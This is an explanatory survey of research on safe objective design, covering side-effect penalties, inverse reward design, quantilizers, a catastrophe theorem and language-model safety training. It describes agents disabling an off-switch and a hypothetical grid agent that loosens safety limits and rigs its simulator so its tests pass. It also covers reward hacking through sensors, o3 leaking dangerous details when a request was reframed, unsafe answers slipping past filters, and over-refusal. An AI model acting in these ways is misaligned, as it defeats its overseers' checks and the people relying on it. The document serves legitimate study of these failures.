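The method that ends the run also failed on most tasks without an unsafe region, so its low scores are weak evidence about safety. The penalty method is a more informative comparison. It succeeded in over 90% of runs when the robots had to visit two goals in order with nothing to avoid, so the unsafe region probably caused it to fail. When Manganaris and colleagues replaced their safety estimate with an ordinary limit on total cost, average success on tasks with safety rules fell from 75% to 5%.

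They prove that their method converges to the best policy as training continues indefinitely, if the environment has a finite number of states and actions. This doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, whose theorem concerns a finite amount of training. In the experiments, the four-legged robot still failed in 15% of runs after five million steps. The agent may also enter the unsafe region many times during training, which a shield with an accurate model would prevent.

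## What can be done about harms the designers did not list?

A shield, a penalty or a budget covers only the harms that someone thought of. To deal with other harms, researchers have tried penalising the agent for any disturbance to its surroundings, having it treat the written reward as evidence of what the designers meant, and limiting how hard it optimises.

### Penalising side effects in general

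Designers who want to penalise change itself have to decide what to compare the world with, how to measure the difference and how much weight to give it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use the usual penalty formula but replace the cost with d(current state; baseline state), which measures how far the world has moved from the baseline. They prefer a penalty to an outright ban because some tasks require irreversible changes, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette. With a suitable weight, the penalty outweighs the small gain a robot gets from a shortcut that breaks a vase, but not the large reward for making the omelette.

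An obvious baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. The penalty then also covers changes other people make, which gives the agent a reason to prevent them. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' test grids, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry customer, and the agent can reach its goal just as quickly whether or not it touches the dish. With this baseline, two of the three measures of change they tested led the agent to take the dish off the belt.

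The designers could instead compare the world with how it would be if the agent had never acted. The customer would have eaten in that world too, so the agent has no reason to interfere. But in another grid, the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation at every later step. Under this baseline, agents often took the vase off, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

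A third baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. The agent is penalized for rescuing the vase once, when it earns the reward, and after that the intact vase is part of the baseline.

| Baseline | Sushi on the belt | Vase on the belt |
|---|---|---|
| World at the start | Takes the customer's dish away | Rescues the vase |
| World without the agent | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase, then puts it back to break |
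| Doing nothing at this step | Leaves the dish alone | Rescues the vase |

The table shows the results for one version of relative reachability, a measure described below. The last baseline needs a correction for delayed effects, because a vase put on a belt doesn't break straight away. The algorithm therefore simulates what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without the action.

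Doing nothing can be a poor baseline for measuring side effects. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving along a winding road. If the agent did nothing, the car would crash and the coffee in it would spill anyway, so the agent receives no penalty for spilling it. A better baseline would be to keep following the road, but it is hard to define a baseline like that for every task.

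### How much has the world changed?

A simple measure of change is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. But this measure gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so one broken vase counts as much as a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues tested it on the box grid from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, where the agent can't exactly restore its starting position whichever way it pushes the box. Both pushes therefore got the same penalty, so the agent took the quicker one, which wedges the box in a corner.

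Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how many other states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1 / number of states) × Σ max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0)

The sum runs over every state s. R(x; s) is 1 if the agent is already in s and 0 if it can never get there from x. Otherwise, R can shrink with the number of steps needed, or it can depend only on whether the agent can get there.

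Suppose that a room contains many vases and that time doesn't matter. From the undamaged room, the agent could bring about any combination of intact and broken vases. Breaking one vase permanently rules out half of these combinations, so d = 0.5. Breaking two gives 0.75, and breaking a hundred gives almost exactly 1. Relative reachability therefore penalizes breaking a hundred vases only about twice as much as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states that people care about, perhaps using human feedback.

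Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure lost abilities instead of lost states. They give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and penalise it for changing how well it could do on them. The method is called attainable utility preservation (AUP), and its training reward for taking action a in state s is

R(s, a) − λ × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, wait)| / Σ Qᵢ(s, wait).

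R is the task reward and λ is the penalty weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn on auxiliary reward i if it takes action a in state s. Both sums run over all the auxiliary rewards, so the penalty is the total change as a share of what the agent could earn by waiting.

Suppose the delivery robot has three auxiliary tasks: displaying the vase, carrying water in it and keeping the floor clear. Each is worth 10 points if the robot waits, but a broken vase cuts them to 0, 0 and 8, a loss of 22 of the 30 points. If we treat a whole trip as one action, the penalty is 0.10 × 22/30 × λ on the short route and a tenth of that on the long one. The robot takes the long route when λ is between about 61 and 273. This is the earlier window for vase penalties in different units, but nobody had to choose a penalty for breaking the vase. If the robot damaged a cabinet or a wet floor, the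 same formula would penalise it for whatever abilities it lost.

Turner and colleagues suggest that abilities tend to rise and fall together. A robot that wrecks a machine gets worse at many tasks, probably including the one its designers should have specified.

### Results on five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested AUP on five grids with random auxiliary rewards. The table shows which versions achieved the best possible outcome in each.

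| Version | Box not wedged | Person not hit | Off-switch left alone | Rescued vase kept safe | Pallet not blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUP | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AUP, baseline without the agent | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| AUP, penalising losses only | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| AUP, learned without a model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
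| Relative reachability | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| No penalty | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

Turner and colleagues tested relative reachability with the baseline that causes agents to undo their own rescues, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. They expect relative reachability would also pass all five tests if it used AUP's baseline and penalised gains as well as losses.

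The off-switch grid shows why a designer might penalise gains in ability as well as losses. In this grid, the run ends after two steps unless the agent disables the switch. An agent that has been switched off can't achieve anything, so disabling the switch leaves it with more abilities than waiting would. A penalty on losses alone doesn't discourage this. But as Krakovna and colleagues point out, a penalty on all change also discourages improvements that people would welcome.

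The version that learned without a model failed on the off-switch because it looked only one step ahead. If the auxiliary reward is 1 point for each step the agent stays on, with a discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points, while waiting one step and disabling it then is worth 249. The penalty is based on that 1-point difference, although the choice is between staying on and shutting down. The successful version avoided this by looking nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid, but designers rarely have such a model.

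If the penalty weight, λ, is too large, inaction becomes a problem again. Reaching the goal earns 1 point but also ends the run, so the agent loses all its auxiliary abilities and incurs the full penalty, λ. The net reward is 1 − λ, so the agent never finishes when λ is above 1. The model-free version left the off-switch alone only when λ was above 1, so no single weight made it both safe in the off-switch grid and useful in the others.

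Turner and colleagues suggest starting with a high penalty weight and lowering it until the agent does something useful. This is sensible because the early mistakes are then mostly failures to act, but somebody still has to notice when side effects begin. Krakovna and colleagues chose the best of eight weights for each grid by checking the hidden performance function, which real designers don't have.

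### Can side-effect penalties work outside a grid?

Exact relative reachability requires comparing every pair of states, which is impractical in anything much larger than a grid. AUP needs only a set of auxiliary rewards, and Turner and colleagues found that five random ones were enough to prevent side effects. On a tiny board, though, a stuck box rules out a large share of the possible outcomes, so almost any random reward will be affected by it. In a hospital, most random rewards would concern things nobody cares about. Turner and colleagues suggest using skills the agent has already learned, such as cleaning or handling vases, as auxiliary tasks.

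Both measures also track what the agent itself can still do. If the delivery robot wakes a patient who then falls asleep again, the robot has lost almost no abilities, so the penalty for the disturbance is almost zero.

*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on AUP, replacing the Q-values with arbitrary scoring functions and adjusting λ while the agent runs. It adjusts λ using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques for controlling error rates. This gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes after a finite amount of data. Designers would still need a way to recognise an undesirable outcome after it happens, but that is easier than listing them all beforehand.

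### Treating the written reward as evidence

Designers usually write a reward function with particular situations in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) argues that the agent should interpret the function in that context. In the paper's example, an engineer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while keeping off the grass. The robot then comes across lava. Because the reward has no term for lava, a robot that takes it literally may drive through.

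Inverse reward design treats the written reward as an observation and infers what the designers might have wanted. It assumes that they chose a reward that works well in the training environment, though not necessarily the best one:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true value of the resulting behaviour in training)

A larger β means that the designers make fewer mistakes. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible true reward:

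P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(written reward | true reward) × P(true reward)

Suppose the delivery robot's designers test it in a building without vases, and they can write a reward for either quick or slow trips. If they want speed, a quick trip is worth 6 and a slow one 2. If they want the robot to take its time, the values are reversed. With β = 1, designers who want speed write the "quick" reward with probability e⁶ / (e⁶ + e²), or 98%, while the others write it 2% of the time. If both wishes were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the designers want speed, given that they wrote the "quick" reward, is also 98%.

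The agent learns nothing about vases from the reward, because the test building had none. Designers who hate breakages would have written the same reward as designers who don't mind them, so every possible penalty for a broken vase stays as likely as it was before the agent saw the reward.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward, because maximising the average would ignore how uncertain the robot is about the reward. If the penalty for breaking a vase could be anywhere from 0 to 100 points, the robot assumes it is 100 and takes the long route. If the range extends to 300, it assumes 300 and stays put. The designers therefore have to choose a range of possible penalties instead of a single penalty.

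### The lava experiment

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in simulated landscapes. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but 5% of the test map was lava. They compared how often a robot entered the lava when it took the written reward literally and when it used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case.

The cautious robot largely avoided the lava. In a harder version of the test, it had no label for lava, only 50 sensor readings for each square. It still avoided the lava when the researchers fitted the written reward directly to those readings. Both robots did worse when a classifier first labeled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

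The method also helped with a form of reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square during training, but in the test some squares registered as grass on the first sensor and as the target on the second. The written reward relied on the second sensor, so the literal robot went to those squares. The cautious robot treated a reward based on the first sensor as equally likely to be the intended one, so it went to a target that both sensors recognised.

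The drawback is that the robot avoids anything new, whether or not it is dangerous. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it would also avoid "a giant pot of gold". They expect that robots will need to ask their designers follow-up questions, but didn't test this.

The robot's caution takes different forms depending on what it compares its options with. If the worst-case calculation gives the starting position a fixed value of zero, a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. If the zero point is the average behaviour from training, the robot tries to do something familiar. The second choice worked best in these experiments, probably because the test maps resembled the training map and a familiar path usually existed. In a building where every corridor is unfamiliar, the robot might have no such path to take.

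Inverse reward design can handle harms that were absent from training, but not harms that were present and overlooked. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), a follow-up paper, states the method's assumption that the written reward leads to approximately optimal behaviour in the training environment. Krakovna and colleagues object that the method doesn't help if the reward was already wrong there. If the test building had contained a vase and the written reward had sent the robot through it, the robot would have taken this as evidence that its designers don't mind broken vases.

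### Choosing a good action instead of the best one

Another approach is to optimise the written reward less. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed an agent called a quantilizer. It starts from a distribution of actions, such as those a person might take, ranks them by expected utility and picks at random from the top few per cent (MIRI, *New paper*, 2015).

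Suppose human couriers choose each of 1,000 delivery plans equally often. Of these, 999 are harmless, and their scores are spread evenly between 0 and 6. The other plan is to drop the parcel down a stairwell. It scores 9 because it is so fast, but it does 100 points of damage that are not included in the score.

| How the robot chooses | Average score | Chance of the stairwell | Expected damage | Score minus damage |
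|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the couriers | 3.0 | 0.1% | 0.1 | 2.9 |
| Random plan from the top 10% | 5.7 | 1% | 1 | 4.7 |
| Random plan from the top 1% | 6.3 | 10% | 10 | −3.7 |
| Always the top plan | 9.0 | 100% | 100 | −91.0 |

Choosing from the top 10% gets much of the available benefit with little damage. Narrowing the choice to the top 1% raises the score slightly but multiplies the damage by ten.

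A robot that picks from the top fraction q of plans can't choose any plan more than 1/q times as often as the couriers do. Its expected damage is therefore at most 1/q times theirs, even for kinds of damage nobody has thought of. Taylor proves that no other strategy with the same limit on damage achieves a higher expected score.

The guarantee depends on how safe the couriers are, and ten times a small risk of disaster may still be too much. It also weakens when the robot makes many separate decisions. Suppose a disaster takes three unusual choices in a row, each of which a courier makes 1% of the time. The couriers would cause it once in a million trips, but a robot that picks from the top 10% at each step could cause it once in a thousand. The robot could avoid this by choosing among whole trips, but then it would have to rank complete plans in advance.

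The limit on damage also doesn't protect benefits that the score leaves out. If some couriers are slow because they stop to help lost visitors, few of their trips will be in the top 10%, so the robot will rarely help anyone. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) proves that quantilizers offer the best guarantee when the unscored part of the objective has an upper limit, as when the score mainly leaves out harms. If the unscored part could be arbitrarily good or bad, only pure imitation comes with a guarantee.

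Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks by training agents to copy the highest-scoring human demonstrations. These quantilizers beat the full optimisers on all three tasks. In a walking task, the score rewarded leaning forward, and an agent that fully optimised the score leaned over and fell. But only one quantilizer, which copied the best 1% of the walking runs, did much better than an agent that copied all of them. On the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than agents that copied all the demonstrations.

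One possible reason is a shortage of data. The best 1% contains about 38 runs for the walking task but only about 4 for the pinball task, the only one of the three where Taylor's guarantee applied.

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* suggests drawing ordinary actions from a generative model that has learned to imitate human behaviour. A developer could draw many samples and choose at random among the best. But if only one sample in a million is good, each success takes about a million samples. In a discussion of risk-averse AI in the newsletter of the research organisation Forethought, one participant called training quantilizers an open problem.

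### Does full optimisation of a fixed objective end in catastrophe?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent will nearly always find a disaster that scores highest, like the one in the bottom row of the courier table. They ask how much the designers would have to tell the agent to prevent this, under different assumptions from the earlier theorem about incomplete objectives.

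In this model, the designers assign each possible outcome a true value between −1 and 1. Before the agent learns how its environment works, they write a "consequentialist" reward function, meaning one that depends only on the outcome and not on how the agent brings it about. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected reward.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparison with two kinds of ignorance:

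- **An uninformed policy.** This is like a robot controlled by an untrained neural network. It falls over and does nothing useful, but it also leaves the world much as it was. The best expected value without any information is V₀.
- **An uninformed reward.** Here a highly capable agent optimises an arbitrary reward with great skill, and might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable. The best expected value is V̄, which they take to be close to zero and far below V₀.

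A result is catastrophic if its expected value falls below a chosen threshold V† between the two, meaning the designers would have been better off with an agent that knew nothing.

The theorem says that if the agent stays above the threshold, the written reward must contain at least

(1 / p) × [V† log₂(V† / b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†) / (1 − b))]

bits of information about the true values. Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a given outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments that designers consider possible, for whichever outcome is easiest. The number b is V̄ plus half the standard deviation of the true value that results from an arbitrary reward. If no outcome is worth less than zero, V̄ alone is enough. The proof assumes that each outcome's value is independent of every other's, and that the values give no clue to which outcomes are possible.

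Suppose one outcome in 1,000 is acceptable and worth 1, the rest are worth 0, and the agent has a one-in-a-million chance of being able to bring about any particular outcome. The designers could check one acceptable outcome and give it the highest reward, but the agent almost certainly can't produce it, so it produces the highest-scoring outcome it can. The designers haven't checked that outcome, so it has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being acceptable. To give the agent an even chance of reaching an outcome they have checked, they would have to check about 700,000.

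### How well do the conditions fit real systems?

For this example, with V† = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the formula gives about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte. Collecting that much information would take at least 4 million human judgements if each is only a choice between two outcomes, which would be expensive but not impossible. Marklund and colleagues get a far larger figure for an AI agent that maintains the software of an electricity grid. They count the agent's entire future record of observations as one outcome, so describing a single acceptable outcome could take terabytes, and the designers might need millions or billions of such descriptions. The case for catastrophe therefore depends on these estimates as well as on the theorem.

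Much also depends on whether the agent can generalise. Nearly all possible records of a working electricity grid are fine for the same reason, so nobody has to judge each one separately. Marklund and colleagues prove a second version of the theorem in which outcomes fall into known groups whose members have equal value, and p becomes the chance that the agent can reach a group. They argue that grouping hardly helps, because the outcomes in a group tend to be possible or impossible together.

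That is questionable for broad groups. If a group contains 10 million outcomes and each independently has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, at least one is almost certainly possible. With p close to 1, the required information in the example drops from 4 million bits to about 4. Real groups probably lie between these extremes. "The lights stay on and nobody interferes with the safety systems" is a broad group that a capable agent could very likely reach, but the designers still have to define "interferes" for an agent that searches for exceptions.

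Marklund and colleagues' grid example shows how that could go wrong. The software agent earns reward for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that its software still passes. The designers could forbid both tricks once they knew about them, but they couldn't list every trick in advance. The coding agents that found new routes to GitHub behaved similarly, on a much smaller scale.

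The model also differs from current practice, in which developers usually stop training well before the agent has fully optimised the reward, and then deploy it with fixed parameters. The deployed agent may no longer be optimising anything explicitly, although Marklund and colleagues note that it might behave as if it were. Developers also correct the reward during training, while the theorem covers only rewards that stay fixed. The paper's claim that its results apply to any objective from modern AI development is therefore too broad. The theorem's conditions would fit better if a company let a much more capable agent pursue a fixed goal without correction.

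### How much optimisation is enough?

If the designers can't supply enough information, Marklund and colleagues' remedy is to limit the agent's capability. They consider an agent that chooses a distribution P over policies to maximise

λ × expected written reward − KL(P, P₀),

where P₀ is an equal mixture of the best uninformed policies, KL measures how far P has moved from it, and λ now stands for the pressure to optimise. At λ = 0 the agent ignores the reward, and as λ grows it comes closer to full optimisation.

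They prove that, however few bits the designers can supply, there is a written reward and a pressure above zero that together give an expected value above V₀. This requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in their true value. They call the result "Goldilocks' Law" because the pressure must be neither too low nor too high.

The courier example follows the same pattern, with the couriers' behaviour as P₀. The agent chooses each plan with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). At λ = 0.3 the robot's average score minus damage is about 3.4, compared with 2.9 for copying the couriers. At λ = 1 the average falls to about −5.3. *Rényi divergence as a secondary objective* shows that this method and quantilization belong to one mathematical family. KL limits how much the probabilities change on average, while a quantilizer limits the largest increase for any single action.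 All the damage here comes from one rare plan, so the quantilizer does better, with an average of 4.7.

Marklund and colleagues describe the outcomes under the right limit as "valuable", but the theorem guarantees only some improvement over V₀, and that improvement could be tiny. It also shows only that a suitable reward exists. The reward in the proof combines a weak signal of the true values with random noise unrelated to them, whereas real errors are rarely so random. If the designers reward fewer outages and forget about safety limits, the error pushes the agent in a particular direction, and even gentle optimisation may make things worse.

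The theorem also gives no way to find the right pressure. In the courier example, we can calculate it only because we know about the stairwell. Designers who didn't know about it would see the score rise steadily as they increased λ, and they couldn't tell from the score when to stop.

Marklund and colleagues see more promise in agents that keep learning what people want while they work than in limiting agents' capability, which also limits how useful they can be. An agent that keeps learning could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed for the robot that encounters lava. Marklund and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether this would prevent catastrophe.

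## How do language-model developers set safety objectives?

Chatbot developers learn much of the objective from people's judgements, because nobody has a formula for a harmful or helpful paragraph, whereas a delivery robot's designers can count broken vases. Developers start with a model that has learned to predict text. *Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) points out that this first stage teaches a model which text is likely, not which behaviour is appropriate. Developers then train the model on example answers (supervised fine-tuning) and finally by reinforcement learning, where the action is a whole response and the reward is a score for it.

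The score usually comes from other models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses to the same request, and developers train a reward model to predict which one people will prefer. The reward model typically uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Li and colleagues also used to learn constraints. Developers can also write rules and have a language model grade each response against them, and many use both methods. They usually also subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, which limits how much the chatbot can change to get a high score.

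Whichever grader developers choose, the chatbot's objective is a proxy that depends on what the grader learned about people's preferences or how it interprets the rules.

A single preference score also combines qualities that developers may want to keep separate. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to become a serial killer. One response is more helpful because it is complete and well organised, while the other is less harmful because it refuses and mentions the legal risks. An annotator who can choose only one response has to decide how much helpfulness makes up for how much harm, and the next annotator may decide differently. The reward model learns a blend of these decisions, so the objective contains a penalty weight on harm that nobody chose.

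### Separate scores for helpfulness and harm

Dai and colleagues had crowdworkers judge helpfulness and safety separately. The crowdworkers first labelled each response as safe or unsafe, where a safe response had to pose no risk in any of 14 categories. They then ranked the responses to each request twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with one another slightly more often on these separate judgements (69% for helpfulness and 67% for safety) than when they gave one overall preference (62%).

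The researchers trained a reward model, R, on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model, C, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. A positive cost means that a response is harmful and a negative cost that it is harmless. The chatbot was trained to achieve

the highest average R, subject to (average C) + d ≤ 0,

where d is a safety margin that the developers choose. This is a constrained problem like the delivery robot's budget, and the algorithm solves it in the same way, with a Lagrange multiplier.

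The team applied the method three times to Alpaca-7B, an early open chatbot. Before the second and third rounds, researchers also tested the model with adversarial prompts to find requests that still produced harmful responses. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of the original model's responses harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. Helpfulness also rose by 364 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players. A gap of that size means the final model's responses would be rated more helpful than the original's in roughly nine of ten comparisons.

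Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed penalty weights from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less, or 5 or more, improved one objective at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but still not as well as the adjustable multiplier, according to GPT-4's comparisons of the responses. This agrees with the robot experiments, but it doesn't show that the multiplier caused the whole fall to 2.45%. Each round also added new requests and labels, and the model had a lot of room to improve because it was harmful half the time at the start.

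Dai and colleagues originally wanted every response to have a cost of zero or less, but this was hard to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they used a weaker constraint that limits only the average cost. An acceptable average can still include a few very bad cases, as with the delivery robot that knocked over a cabinet. For example, nine harmless responses with a cost of −1 each can offset a harmful one with a cost of 8. A larger margin d helps, but it helps less if the harmless responses have even lower costs.

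Later researchers have worked on this weakness. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes one successor that replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence safety guarantee, and another that constrains the whole distribution of costs. Its own method applies the trade-off between reward and cost when the chatbot responds, without changing the chatbot's training.

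The cost model can also be wrong. It correctly classified 96% of test responses as safe or unsafe in the first round, but only 86% in the third.

### Grading the answer instead of the request

Dai and colleagues' graders score responses, but much safety training has focused on the request. Developers decided which requests were acceptable, then trained the model to answer those and refuse the rest. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) show how this approach failed in o3, an OpenAI model. They asked it twice for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 gave the details in full when the request read like an engineering exercise, but refused when it began with "tell me how to". The information was equally dangerous both times, but o3 had learned to base its decision on the user's apparent intent.

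Many requests in biology and computer security have both legitimate and harmful uses. If a model can only answer in full or refuse, its developers have to choose between giving dangerous details to some people and withholding ordinary science from many others. To avoid this choice, Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI developed safe-completion training, which the company used for GPT-5.

The training has two stages. Each safety-related request belongs to a category, such as privacy or illicit wrongdoing, with a written specification of which answers are unsafe. In the first stage, a reasoning model reads the request and the specification, then chooses whether to answer fully, give general guidance without operational detail, or decline with a reason and some alternatives. A second model discards the unsafe answers. The chatbot then learns to reproduce the remaining reasoning and answers from the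 request alone, so it has to learn the rules during training.

The second stage is reinforcement learning. One grader gives the response a safety score, s, from 0 for a severe violation of the specification to 1 for none. Another gives it a helpfulness score, h, also from 0 to 1. The reward is

r = h × s.

Helpfulness includes indirect help, such as explaining clearly why the model won't answer or suggesting a safer way to reach the same goal. The table applies the formula to invented scores for four responses to a dangerous request.

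| Response | Helpfulness, h | Safety, s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Detailed answer, borderline violation | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.54 |

An advantage of multiplying a helpfulness score by a safety score, rather than subtracting a penalty, is that a severe violation cancels the whole reward, however helpful the response is. A bare refusal also gets little reward, so the chatbot can't do well by refusing everything, as it could if the objective counted only harm.

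But the last row shows that the objective is not a strict limit. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as being as helpful as possible while strictly following the safety policy, yet a borderline violation can score higher than a perfectly safe answer if it is helpful enough and the grader scores borderline cases leniently enough. The developers no longer set a penalty weight, so the grader's scale now sets the trade-off between helpfulness and safety.

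OpenAI also rewrote the rules that the grader applies. Under its old policy on wrongdoing, an answer's safety depended on whether the user was asking for instructions. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would make a harmful act materially easier. A chatbot may therefore outline the methods car thieves use but not give a working procedure. The user's intentions still matter when they are clear. If somebody announces a plan to blow up a building, the model should refuse to give even general information that it would give to others.

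### Does it work better than refusal training?

To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe-completions, and kept the rest of the training the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, but these models differ in many other ways, so that comparison is weaker evidence about the reward's effect.

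Human reviewers read pairs of responses to 2,000 real ChatGPT requests on illicit behaviour, without knowing which model wrote each one. They judged safety by their own standards, because the researchers didn't show them OpenAI's policy.

| Model | Responses judged safe | Judged the more helpful of the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Test model, refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Test model, safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
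| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

The newer models were much more helpful but only slightly safer. Reviewers still judged about one in ten responses from the better models to be unsafe. However, the share of responses with the lowest safety rating fell by a third in the controlled pair and by half between o3 and GPT-5.

Automated graders found a similar pattern on about 9,000 requests. In the controlled pair, safety improved on requests with both good and bad uses and stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious ones. Helpfulness on malicious requests rose by more than 1 point on a four-point scale. Some of this rise comes from how the scale is defined. A bare refusal gets 1 point and a refusal with safety advice gets 2, and the new training rewards adding such advice. The reviewers' preferences suggest that people value the added advice too.

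Yuan and colleagues also compared how harmful the unsafe answers were. On 620 requests related to biological risk, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit behaviour, which Yuan and colleagues think reflects milder failures.

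These results come from the company that developed the method, but they are more convincing than a comparison of finished products because one pair of models differed only in safety training. When a model can do more than comply or refuse, reducing either over-refusal or harmful compliance need not increase the other. Other researchers are taking similar approaches. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, doesn't change which requests a model refuses, but adjusts the refusals so that they explain and offer something constructive.

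### Scoring the reasoning separately

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, which in principle should help them tell a harmful request from a harmless one that looks dangerous. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, suspect that the reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. They gave 1,000 harmful requests to four open models. The reasoning seldom explored a harmful interpretation, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too.

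SEAR is a small language model, with 1.5 billion parameters, meant to think through a dangerous request and still answer safely. On harmful requests, its training therefore rewards the reasoning with up to 0.3 for being harmful, as judged by an automated moderation tool, and the answer with up to 1 for being safe. On harmless requests, the model earns a reward for being helpful.

Kim and Kumar first added the two scores and used the total as the reward for the whole response. The answers soon became about as safe as they could get, so the reasoning score dominated the rest of training. The reasoning became increasingly harmful, even on harmless requests, and the answers to those requests became less helpful. They then ignored any attempt whose answer was already fully safe. Safe answers usually follow safe reasoning, so training for safer answers also made the reasoning less harmful.

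A single total score doesn't show which part of a response needs to change. Suppose one attempt scores 0.3 for the safety of its reasoning and 0.7 for the safety of its answer, while another scores 0 and 1.0. Both total 1.0, so training favours neither. Kim and Kumar scored the reasoning and the answer separately and applied each score only to its own part of the text. The first attempt's reasoning then counts as better than the second's, and its answer as worse. Girgis and colleagues ran into a related problem when they added several signals before normalising them.

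The next table compares three versions trained from the same starting model. The combined score summarises how often a model resisted attacks and how often it answered harmless requests that look dangerous. The last two columns show how safe the model's answers were, from 0 to 1, on two sets of harmful requests after the researchers replaced the start of its reasoning with harmful text.

| Training reward | Combined score | Safety on ClearHarm | Safety on Fortress |
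|---|---|---|---|
| Answer safety only | 0.892 | 0.869 | 0.769 |
| Both scores added | 0.910 | 0.894 | 0.798 |
| Both scores kept separate (SEAR) | 0.930 | 0.901 | 0.815 |

SEAR also beat an earlier safety-trained model with 7 billion parameters, which had a combined score of 0.909. The order is consistent, but the differences are small. Each row describes one model, made by averaging the parameters from four training runs, and Kim and Kumar acknowledge that quality varied between runs.

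The combined score is also hard to interpret. It is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared rates. A score of 0.930 could mean 93% on both, or perfect safety with about 85% of harmless requests answered. A model that resisted every attack by refusing everything would still score 0.71, compared with 0.50 under the usual average, so this measure gives higher scores to models that do well on one rate and badly on the other.

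If a model is trained to reason harmfully, its reasoning may contain the details that its answer leaves out, so a developer would have to hide the reasoning from users. Developers who check the reasoning for bad intentions would also find it harder to tell a real harmful plan from an exercise. Kim and Kumar themselves suggest that other kinds of exploration may reduce over-refusal better than following the most harmful path.

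### How a safety filter can select unsafe answers

Developers can add another safeguard after training, called constrained best-of-N sampling. The language model generates several responses to a request, a safety model rejects those it classifies as dangerous, and a reward model picks the best of the rest. This resembles a shield, except that the filter is a learned model and makes mistakes. Picking the response with the highest reward can favor dangerous responses that the filter missed.

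Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026), in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, define safety hacking as choosing a response that passes the learned filter but is in fact unsafe. Suppose that 1% of the responses a model writes are unsafe, pass the filter and outscore every safe response. One of these then wins whenever at least one appears among the N candidates. The probability of safety hacking is therefore at least

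1 − 0.99ᴺ.

| Responses to choose from | Probability of an unsafe choice |
|---|---|
| 1 | at least 1% |
| 10 | at least 10% |
| 100 | at least 63% |
| 500 | at least 99% |

With a more accurate filter, it takes more responses before an unsafe one becomes likely. If 1 in 10,000 responses is unsafe, the probability of at least one unsafe response still reaches 95% with about 30,000 responses. Wachi and colleagues prove that this can happen however small the average errors of the filter and the reward model are. A developer who knows only that the filter is 99.99% accurate therefore can't tell whether the system is safe.

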